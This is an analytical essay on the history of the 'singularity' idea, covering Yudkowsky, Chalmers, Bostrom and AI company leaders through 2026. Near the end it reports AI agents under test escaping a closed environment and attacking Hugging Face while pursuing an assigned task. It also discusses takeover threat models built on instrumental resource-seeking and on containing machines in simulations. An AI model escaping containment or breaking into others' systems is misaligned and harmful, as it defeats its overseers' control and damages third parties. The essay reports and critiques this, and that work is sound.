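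One of the principles, however, is called Apotheosis, or becoming a god. It is the prospect of endless growth and life for every human being, "not for a billion years" but forever. Yudkowsky called this possible but never promised it. He acknowledged that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms. He wrote that even a singularity that killed everyone could be a goal for humanity to share, since dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

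He gave several reasons to move quickly. Someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. Bans would push the work towards rogue states and terrorists. Delay would also mean more deaths, since about 150,000 people died every day. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live to see the Apotheosis.

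The figure of 150,000 deaths a day is correct, but it supports haste only if waiting doesn't make success more likely. A year's delay would mean about 55 million deaths, assuming that the singularity would have prevented all of them. The world had about six billion people in 2000, so if a year of careful work cut the risk of extinction by just one percentage point, it would save an expected 60 million lives, more than the delay would lose.

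### "Nature was allowed to kill me"

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. By April 2001, when he last revised the *Principles*, he had started writing about "Friendly AI", a machine whose designers have made sure it is benevolent. He noted there that he had once been sure a superintelligent machine would be supremely ethical, but that things had become "a bit more complicated". He had added friendliness to the existing plan as a precaution.

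The larger change came from a science fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write. It featured an imaginary physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any thinking. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he explains that this gave him a third example, after human intelligence and natural selection, of a process that can "squeeze" the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Seen this way, intelligence steers towards whatever goal its makers give it, and it will aim at good ends only if they build those in.

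He then considered what his 1997 design would have done. He thought that, roughly, it would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. A machine that has yet to discover its purpose has good reason to collect resources useful for any purpose, including the matter that people are made of.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes how his thinking changed in late 2002. He had known that he could die, and always wore a seat belt, but he had treated the future as indestructible. He had believed that if humanity survived long enough, the singularity would happen and would be too clever to go wrong. He then understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments for taking the risk. He decided that he had to stop and say that he didn't know how to build a superintelligent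 machine safely.

He also rejected an argument he had once used, that if you slow down for safety, a careless rival will get there first. He answered that a fatal mistake kills you even if you are the best of the candidates. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments on the essay. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful machine, so the careful team would probably lose. Another reader replied that there is no point in arriving first with a machine you don't know is safe.

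They were answering different questions. The reply is right about what one team should build, but it doesn't help if the rival keeps going, and Yudkowsky's decision to stop didn't stop anyone else.

The account needs some caution, since Yudkowsky wrote it about six years later and warned that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the years. A reader remembered most of the change as happening about a year earlier, which fits the 2001 revision of the *Principles*. No experiment prompted the change. Yudkowsky had become confident in the singularity through reasoning and lost that confidence the same way, and one commenter asked how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current views. His later reasoning is better because it exposes a hidden assumption in the earlier reasoning. It shows that a superintelligence could be deadly, but not how likely that is.

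The Institute had planned to set off an intelligence explosion, but its purpose changed with him. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

### Two organisations with one word

The Institute still needed an audience, and it found one through the Singularity Summit, a conference held every year from 2006 to 2012. Kurzweil spoke at the first, at Stanford University, as did sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The Summit brought Kurzweil's followers together with people who thought his smooth curves left out the main danger.

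In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which taught entrepreneurs and executives to use fast-improving technologies against problems such as poverty and disease. Its students didn't need to believe in superhuman machines or worry about them. By then the Institute had come to think that a superhuman machine might go irreversibly wrong. The university used "singularity" to mean rapid progress, while the Institute used it to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

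Yudkowsky had complained about this drift years before. In a letter to a programmers' magazine, which he reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he objected to using the word for the fast pace of change. He traced the word's meaning from mathematical infinity to the centre of a black hole, then to a breakdown in our ability to understand the future, and then back to infinities.

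In December 2012 Singularity University took over the Summit, and the Institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. The immediate reason was a business arrangement, but Yudkowsky had little wish to keep the word "singularity". He has since told readers to forget the term, because it has picked up "unsavory connotations" and his own concern has little to do with Moore's law.

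### Chalmers takes the argument apart

The Summit of 2009 also led to the most careful statement of the argument. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, expanded his talk there into his 2010 paper. His three steps lead from human-level machines (AI) to machines more intelligent than any human (AI+) and then to vastly more intelligent ones (AI++).

| Premise | How soon | Chalmers's reason | Where it could fail |
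|---|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | within centuries | The brain is a machine that people could copy, and evolution produced intelligence without even trying | Thinking may need more than a machine, or copying may prove too hard |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+ | within decades of AI | Engineers can extend the method that produced the AI | Some methods can't be extended |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | within decades of AI+ | Each machine can design a better one | The gains may shrink |

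The second premise is less obvious than it looks. People can already create human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at having children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Chalmers points out that copying a brain has the same problem, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. The method that best supports the first premise may therefore not support the second. Speeding up the copy would help, but he needs a method that engineers can keep improving.

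The third premise depends on the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each machine is 10% more capable than its designer, the fiftieth is about 117 times as capable as the original designer. If the gain halves each time, as in Walsh's example, no machine gets more than 22% ahead of the original designer. Chalmers took such diminishing returns seriously, but he thought the main obstacles would probably be motivational, with people or machines able to continue but choosing not to.

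The qualification "absent defeaters" is the most important part of Chalmers's argument, because one of the defeaters is deliberate prevention. Vinge had claimed that a ban would only ensure that somebody else developed the technology first. Chalmers leaves prevention open, so his conclusion is compatible with people deciding not to build AI++.

He keeps Good's central step, in which a machine that surpasses its designers can design one that surpasses it. He drops the word "unquestionably", any date within a lifetime, and the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. His version also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It works for any ability that helps a system make others with more of that ability, as long as other important abilities rise along with it.

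Good had dealt with control in a clause about docility, but Chalmers treats it as a problem with several parts. If Immanuel Kant was right that reason itself leads to morality, a sufficiently rational machine might turn out moral, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 1997. But if David Hume was right that reason serves whatever goals a mind already has, the builders must supply the values. Chalmers recommends building the first such machines inside simulated worlds, though he accepts that no simulation is completely sealed, because watching a machine lets information out.

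### A hundred months

Chalmers also discusses immortality. He suggests that people might have to upload and then enhance themselves to live in a world of AI++, and he argues that an upload could be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace the brain piece by piece with parts that work identically. If experience faded along the way, the patient's judgement would at some stage be perfectly normal and yet wrong about almost everything the patient was feeling. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that experience would continue. This is a better reply than Moravec's button, which tested only what the patient said, but it still relies on what seems plausible.

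It is harder to say whether the upload is the same person. Chalmers shares the doubt about a scan that leaves the original alive, but he also imagines replacing 1% of a brain every month for 100 months. Nobody would say that the patient died in any particular month, so the patient seems to survive. The weakness in this argument is that small steps can add up. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to destroy it, but if you keep removing grains, the heap is eventually gone.

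Chalmers concludes that gradual uploading is the safest kind. If people die before uploading is possible, he suggests, later machines might reconstruct them from the records they leave, which is close to Kurzweil's plan for his father. Chalmers still offers hope of surviving death, but it is now separate from the forecast, so a reader can reject everything he writes about uploading and still accept all three premises.

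### A subject for scholars?

*Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues in 2012, tried to open the whole subject to academic criticism. Supporters and sceptics both contributed chapters, many followed by a critic's short reply. Diane Proudfoot attacks the promises of software immortality, and Theodore Modis argues that the singularity can't happen. The volume also reprints Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, in which he warns that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. The philosopher Colin Allen begins his reply, "Friendly Advice?", with that warning.

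The logician Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors made the bluntest charge in the collection, that believers in the singularity are fideists, people who believe on faith. They compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, as an event that is weighty, unseen and remote in time, and found that neither the logical arguments nor the evidence for it met the usual standards for rational belief. They said that the singularity might still happen.

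The charge is fair to anyone who is certain, but it has much less force against people who think there is a real chance of disaster. Someone who buys fire insurance doesn't need to prove that the house will burn. The move from hope to hazard therefore also lowered the standard of proof. That is an advantage, but also a temptation, because almost any frightening story becomes worth attention if a small chance is enough. A serious risk differs from a mere story in that each step leading to it can survive criticism. Chalmers's steps can be tested this way.

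The dispute over whether the subject was respectable continued. In its introduction, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, published by Scientific American, lists Yudkowsky among smart people who believe preposterous things, next to the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. In 2016 Amnon Eden, one of the editors of the 2012 collection, published a report for policy makers with a subtitle that refers to a "Battle on the Legitimacy of the Debate". He wanted to separate the sound arguments on both sides from the fallacies that had kept the question unsettled.

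### Bostrom avoids the word

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had spoken at the first Summit, solved the reputation problem by using different words. Early in *Superintelligence* (2014), he explains that people have used "singularity" in many different senses and that it has acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of those meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred more exact terms, such as "intelligence explosion".

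The book also gave a reason, missing from Vinge's fears, to expect harm without knowing the machine's goals. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is Hume's side of the dispute. He then argues that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better with more computers and energy, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Either might therefore compete with people for resources without hating them.

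The argument depends on its premises, which critics can dispute. It is strongest for a machine that pursues one goal without limit and is far more powerful than anything that could oppose it. A machine with a limited goal, or with many equally capable rivals, has less reason to take over.

### Did the religious structure go too?

There is a good argument that the turn from hope to hazard broke with religious hope. Yudkowsky's earlier belief that the future was indestructible was very like a belief in providence, and he gave it up. Moravec and Kurzweil described an evolutionary process that carried everyone forward, while he now saw an indifferent universe and a technical problem that might be too hard to solve. In his account, belief earned nobody a place in the new world. People who warn about nuclear war also describe a sudden catastrophe that human effort could prevent, and nobody calls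 them religious for that alone.

The opposing argument is that only the emphasis changed, from hope to danger. The movement still expected one event, perhaps within a lifetime, to bring permanent paradise or extinction, and still believed that a small group understood what was coming and had to act before it was too late. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "The apocalypse does not need to be fair to you." In Wessinger's classification, the movement had only passed from progressive to avertive millennialism. The hope of a reward also remained. The New Statesman (2025) describes Yudkowsky's collected essays as ending with a godlike AI that brings back a perfect simulation of you to live forever. That is a hostile summary of a work mostly about how to reason, but Yudkowsky did go on hoping for a good superintelligence. Bostrom's book closes by looking forward to a "compassionate and jubilant" use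 of the resources of the cosmos.

The plots are alike, but the line about the apocalypse reverses the religious idea. The judgement in Revelation rewards people for what they have done, while effort and good intentions make no difference in Yudkowsky's apocalypse. Without the hope of endless life, the case for hurrying in the *Principles* loses its main benefit, the chance to save people's grandparents. The case for danger does not depend on that hope, because someone who thinks uploading is impossible can still fear a machine that takes the world's resources.

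The hope returns when Bostrom explains how much is at stake. He estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 human lives, a number he gets by counting minds that run on computers. A reader who doubts that an uploaded mind would be a person has to leave those lives out and count only the seven billion people alive in 2014 and their biological descendants.

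## The word in the mouths of AI company leaders, 2015 to 2026

In 2014 Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because of its utopian and near-religious associations. By 2026 the heads of the companies building the most capable machines were using it to describe the present. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman said in July of that year. Altman co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015 and now runs it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that in OpenAI's early days Altman and his colleagues talked about superintelligence over lunch but did not expect to see it themselves.

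Elon Musk, who also co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, agrees with him. Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI company DeepMind with Shane Legg, says we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

I. J. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil were all forecasting. A claim about the present should be easier to check than a forecast, provided the speaker defines "singularity".

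### Altman's smooth curve

Altman gave the fullest explanation in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He spent most of the post explaining how ordinary this feels, as people quickly get used to each new ability and ask for the next. He expected systems that "figure out novel insights" in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. In the 2030s, he wrote, intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant", but people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

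Three feedback loops drive Altman's forecast. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because the systems do not yet rewrite themselves unaided. Products built on AI earn money, which pays for more data centres. If people build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots could dig the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. The first loop is a weak form of Good's argument, and the second resembles Kurzweil's point about spending. The third does not yet exist. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) thought that new research on AI systems that improve their own code supported Altman, though people argued fiercely about the claim on social media.

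Altman says that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true of any exponential curve. Something that doubles every year will be 32 times larger in five years and was 32 times smaller five years ago, whichever year you start from. Someone on the curve in 1950 could therefore have written the same sentence, and the curve has no horizon for anyone to pass.

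Altman does not say what lies beyond his horizon or why nobody can see it. Vinge used the idea for a point beyond which forecasting fails, whereas Altman makes forecasts for 2027 and 2035. His comparison does match the physics in one way, because a traveller who crosses a real event horizon notices nothing unusual. But his prediction that life after the horizon will feel normal is very hard to test, because life would also feel normal if we had not crossed it.

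Altman's post keeps some of the older hopes in a milder form. He writes that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people will probably choose to "plug in" through brain-computer interfaces. He thinks space colonies might begin around 2035. He mentions that people still die of disease and hopes that AI will find cures, but he does not promise endless life.

Altman says the good outcome depends on developers first solving the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term. Then they must make superintelligence cheap and prevent any one company or country from controlling too much of it. He doesn't explain how to solve the alignment problem, although he says the takeoff has already begun. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to reassure people when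 "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman ends with a sentence phrased as a blessing: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence."

### Musk's year of the singularity

Musk has mostly used the word in posts and interviews. In early January 2026, as his AI company, xAI, closed a $20 billion funding round, he said that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he described it as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", and expected it to bring an era of extraordinary abundance. He was speaking on the podcast of Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

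Later that month Musk called the present "just the very early stages of the singularity". He was reacting to Moltbook, a social network where AI programs post messages to one another. Fortune (2026) describes them exchanging advice on automating Android phones, while one complained about its human owner and another claimed to have a sister. Musk added that people currently use "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun". This is correct, since Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output and people use a tiny part of that. His use of the Sun's power as a measure recalls Kurzweil's sixth epoch, in which intelligence uses the matter and energy of the universe for its own purposes.

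In 2024 Musk predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental tasks, would arrive by 2025. When it did not, he changed the year to 2026, according to Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles. Electrek suspects that he wants to distract investors from falling car sales at Tesla, another of his companies. Whatever his motive, the failed prediction is a good reason not to rely on his confidence.

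### Amodei's longer lives

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (not the critical account of Kurzweil with the same title), Amodei says he dislikes hearing AI company leaders talk as if they had to bring about the future single-handed, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see practical technical goals in religious terms. He also avoids talk of uploaded minds and space travel, because a science fiction tone carries hidden assumptions about which future is desirable.

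He also objects to the singularity on practical grounds. He uses "the Singularity" to mean a transformation within seconds or days, as machines build better machines and solve every problem almost at once. He asks how much extra intelligence helps with a particular task, and what else the task needs. Cells grow at their own speed, physicists may lack data that only a larger particle accelerator can supply, and the law requires clinical trials. Some systems are also too chaotic to predict far ahead. He thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but expects these limits to make the effect on science smaller than many people imagine.

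This answers the strong version of Good's argument better than a flat denial would, because machines may improve themselves rapidly and still have to wait for slow biological processes, such as the aging of a mouse.

He still imagines AI systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and thought these might exist as early as 2026. He expects them to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of their arrival. He reasons that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of the field's progress, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make ten times as many. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool based on a bacterial defence that biologists had known about since the 1980s but took 25 years to put to use.

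A cleverer researcher might have found the CRISPR tool sooner, but the example was chosen with hindsight. In 1990 biologists knew thousands of odd facts about bacteria, and only experiments could show which would lead to a tool.

His forecast for ageing returns to the older promise of endless life. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years in the twentieth century, so he considers it "on trend" for a compressed century to double it again, to 150. After that, people might reach "escape velocity" and live as long as they want, though he says there is "no guarantee this is biologically possible".

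The historical trend supports a much smaller increase in life expectancy than Amodei's figure of 150, which he reaches by treating the twentieth-century gain as a doubling that could be repeated. That gain was 35 years, and another 35 would bring life expectancy to 110. At Oeppen and Vaupel's rate of three months a year, it would rise by 25 years in a century, to 100. Most of the twentieth-century gain also came from preventing deaths in childhood, as Amodei acknowledges. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years of age, so moving the usual age of death from 75 to 150 would require death rates more than 600 times lower at every adult age. Amodei cites some drugs that lengthen rats' lives by 25–50% as evidence that ageing can be slowed, but an effect of that size in people would still fall well short of 150.

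He is more cautious about mind uploading, which he thinks is "almost certainly possible in principle" but probably not within his five-to-ten-year timeframe.

| Older promise | Kurzweil | Altman, 2025 | Amodei, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines more intelligent than people | human level by 2029, far beyond it by 2045 | close | perhaps as early as 2026 |
| Machines that improve machines | yes | a "larval" form already | probably, with limited effect |
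| People merge with machines | from the 2030s | slowly, for those who choose it | no forecast |
| Indefinite life | escape velocity in 2029 | no promise | possible after a lifespan of 150 |
| Uploading | yes | no mention | possible, but later |
| The return of the dead | his father, as a re-creation | no mention | no mention |

Both men drop the promise with the least support, the return of the dead. They keep the promises of abundance and better health, which don't depend on any theory of personal identity.

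The blog Continuations finds a longing for salvation beneath Amodei's numbers and footnotes. Some of his language supports this reading, since he calls his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty" and expects it to move many people to tears. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he published a darker sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026 because he feared that governments and the public vastly underestimated the risks. The sequel describes AI as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which will test humanity as a species. Like Good, Amodei has now written about both the hope and the danger.

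### Does any definition fit?

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that none of the company leaders had defined the word, so he tried several definitions himself in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Good's definition requires machines to far surpass people in all intellectual activities. Marcus judged that current systems could do no more than two of the ten tasks he had listed for a bet on whether AI could match the best human experts. Kurzweil's definition requires people to merge with AI, which has not happened. Another definition requires technology to escape human control, which in his view it has not, since people can still switch it off.

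The second of these judgements is the easiest to accept. Marcus marks the ten tasks himself and has bet on the result. Machines have also been improving at some of the most demanding kinds of thinking. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was telling officials that Astra, then its newest model, had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Still, a machine that is brilliant at proofs can be unreliable at other tasks.

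In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about this and other recent advances. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping is only part of what a singularity would involve. The AI would also have to set its own goals and keep itself running, whereas these agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Marcus adds that OpenAI was testing the agents without its usual safeguards.

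Jackson's distinction is sound but not very reassuring, because Bostrom's argument never depended on machines inventing their own goals. He argued that machines with very different goals would seek the same means, and an agent that breaks into other people's computers while pursuing an assigned task is a small example of this.

Marcus doubts that any single moment will deserve to be called the singularity. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions and that machines will surpass people on each at a different time. He prefers Hassabis's word "foothills" to the other leaders' remarks.

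### Churches of AI

A few people have made the religion explicit. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015 to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI, and closed it about five years later. According to the Swiss broadcaster SRF, the Turing Church has a newsletter, a Facebook page and a chat server, but no altar or tower. Its members want to lead humanity to the next phase of evolution and to use technology to create God, who Kurzweil said does not exist yet.

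Another group, the Church of AI, calls itself a "cybernetic collective", according to *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird* ("When technology becomes religion"), an article in the German newspaper taz. It hopes to build an artificial being that will support, care for and control its community. It promises salvation through the singularity, by which it means the merging of people and machines. It says it combines the aim of religion with the method of science, almost the same words the occultist Aleister Crowley used as the motto of his journal in 1909.

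The Vatican replied to such hopes in January 2025 in *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence. It warns that substituting a human creation for God is idolatry, and that people who do so end up worshipping themselves. A Catholic could accept every date in Kurzweil's forecast and still make this objection, because it doesn't depend on how clever the machines become.

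These churches are weak evidence about the AI industry, because founding one takes little more than a website. Behaviour inside the companies is better evidence. taz reports that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, saw himself as a kind of spiritual leader there and had employees chant "Feel the AGI!" The newspaper nevertheless describes most talk of salvation and doom as marketing, which helps the companies raise huge sums while their customers see little profit. Marketing may explain why such talk has become so loud, but it doesn't explain the earlier claims of Good and Vinge, who had no AI product to sell.

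### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a different explanation of why companies pursue AGI, based on seven movements they group under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligent life to spread through the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, are people like the members of LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who might live in the far future.

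DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents a 2024 paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal. In the paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind much of the work on AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, contempt for disabled people and other eugenicist attitudes survive in the movement to build it. They believe the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps developers avoid responsibility.

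In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the human rights consultant Jaiswal (2025) describes two waves of eugenics. The first tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. The second, from the late twentieth century, used genetic and other technologies, and the choices were supposed to belong to individuals. Torres, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and treats the next three movements in the acronym as variations on it. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit, but says this is only part of the explanation.

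The historical link to eugenics is real in the case of Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. It is much weaker elsewhere. Good's argument concerns machine design, and neither it nor Solomonoff's equations have anything to do with human heredity. Even if the forecast were proven to have come from eugenics, that would not count against it, just as Lemaître's priesthood doesn't count against the Big Bang.

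*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a critical reply in Asterisk, questions whether the label is informative. One reason to doubt that it is: Yudkowsky belongs to at least three of the seven movements and wants developers to stop building AGI, while others in the same movements are racing to build it. The label therefore can't explain why somebody builds AGI. It is more useful for tracing who knew whom, and how ideas passed from the Extropians' mailing list to the people who later started companies.

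Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on what the eugenicists believed. Engineers can test whether a system is safe if they know what it is for. A system meant to do anything has no defined uses, so nobody can write a complete set of tests for it. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building AI for specific tasks. Defenders of AGI still have to answer this argument. Companies that test a general system for particular dangers before releasing it have answered it only in part.

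### Who believes in it, and what follows from believing

Fisher and Severini divide the people in this debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to transform society, and sceptics, who doubt it will. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves possible. Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists and sceptics differ mainly over history and philosophy, such as whether intelligence needs a living body, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technology follows a long-term curve. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, is an example that supports their argument, since he has attributed his fear of the technology partly to being "mildly depressed".

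They add that the strong belief reinforces itself. Anyone convinced that superhuman machines are coming regardless has a reason to build them first, and each company that hurries gives its rivals another reason to believe. Vinge made the same prediction about governments. Amodei avoids the word "singularity" but calls the change inevitable, so by this measure he still holds the assumption that made the word powerful.

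The paper's claim that the disagreement is philosophical was more convincing in January 2025, when it was published, than it is now. Whether AI speeds up AI research is a factual question that people can increasingly answer by measurement.

The belief has also spread beyond the industry. According to the Swiss broadcaster SRF, the media scholar Michael Latzer found that 45% of Swiss internet users believe in a future superintelligence, and that 25% of regular ChatGPT users expect the technology to let people overtake biological evolution. SRF gives neither the wording of the questions nor the size of the sample. The 45% does not measure religious feeling, because "believe in" can mean no more than "expect", and someone may expect superintelligence with dread. The smaller figure is closer to transhumanism, but it describes only people who chose to use ChatGPT regularly. Latzer worries that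 blind belief in algorithms will crowd out critical judgement and that people who question progress will be treated as heretics.

### The old dates in 2026

Good's dates, 1978 and the end of the twentieth century, have passed. Von Foerster's joke date, 13 November 2026, is five weeks away. Kurzweil forecast that machines will match people by 2029, three years from now, and the period Vinge predicted ends in 2030.

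Solomonoff's model is the most useful comparison because he was nearly right about the hardware. He expected a machine with the power of a brain to cost about $10,000 in 2025. If a brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, as Kurzweil estimated, three of Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards can match that rate for about $6,000, using the less precise arithmetic of neural networks. At Solomonoff's price, the $20 billion that Musk raised in January 2026 would buy the equivalent of 200 times the world's computer scientists. In his equations, a community of that size halves the cost of computing about once a week. Computing costs have not fallen nearly that fast, so cheap hardware was not enough. Solomonoff had said that a program able to do a computer scientist's work was also needed.

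Axios reported in August 2026 that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better successors with little human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the enormous computing systems that train new models. Anthropic said that Claude was already helping to build its successors and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Investors were also putting money into the idea. Lilian Weng had joined OpenAI to lead its work on self-improvement, leaving a company she had co-founded, and former Google researchers were starting Discovery Loop, which planned to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs.

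The share of the work that AI does can give a misleading idea of how much faster the work goes. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI. Suppose programming takes half of a research team's time and AI does 90% of it instantly. The team still has 55% of its old work to do, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did 90% of everything, the team could work at most ten times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining tenth. Good's intelligence explosion would require AI to do that tenth too, and the gains to continue afterwards.

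Kendiukhov thought that evidence of an explosion might appear this early. In an explosion, each generation of AI would shorten the work on the next by more than the previous one did. Faster releases alone would not show this, because the companies have also been spending far more on computers and staff. They would have to report how much research a fixed team with a fixed amount of computing gets done with each new model. If that figure rises by a steady amount, Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is wrong, at least for now. If each rise is larger than the last, people who say the singularity has begun will have better evidence than remarks on a podcast.
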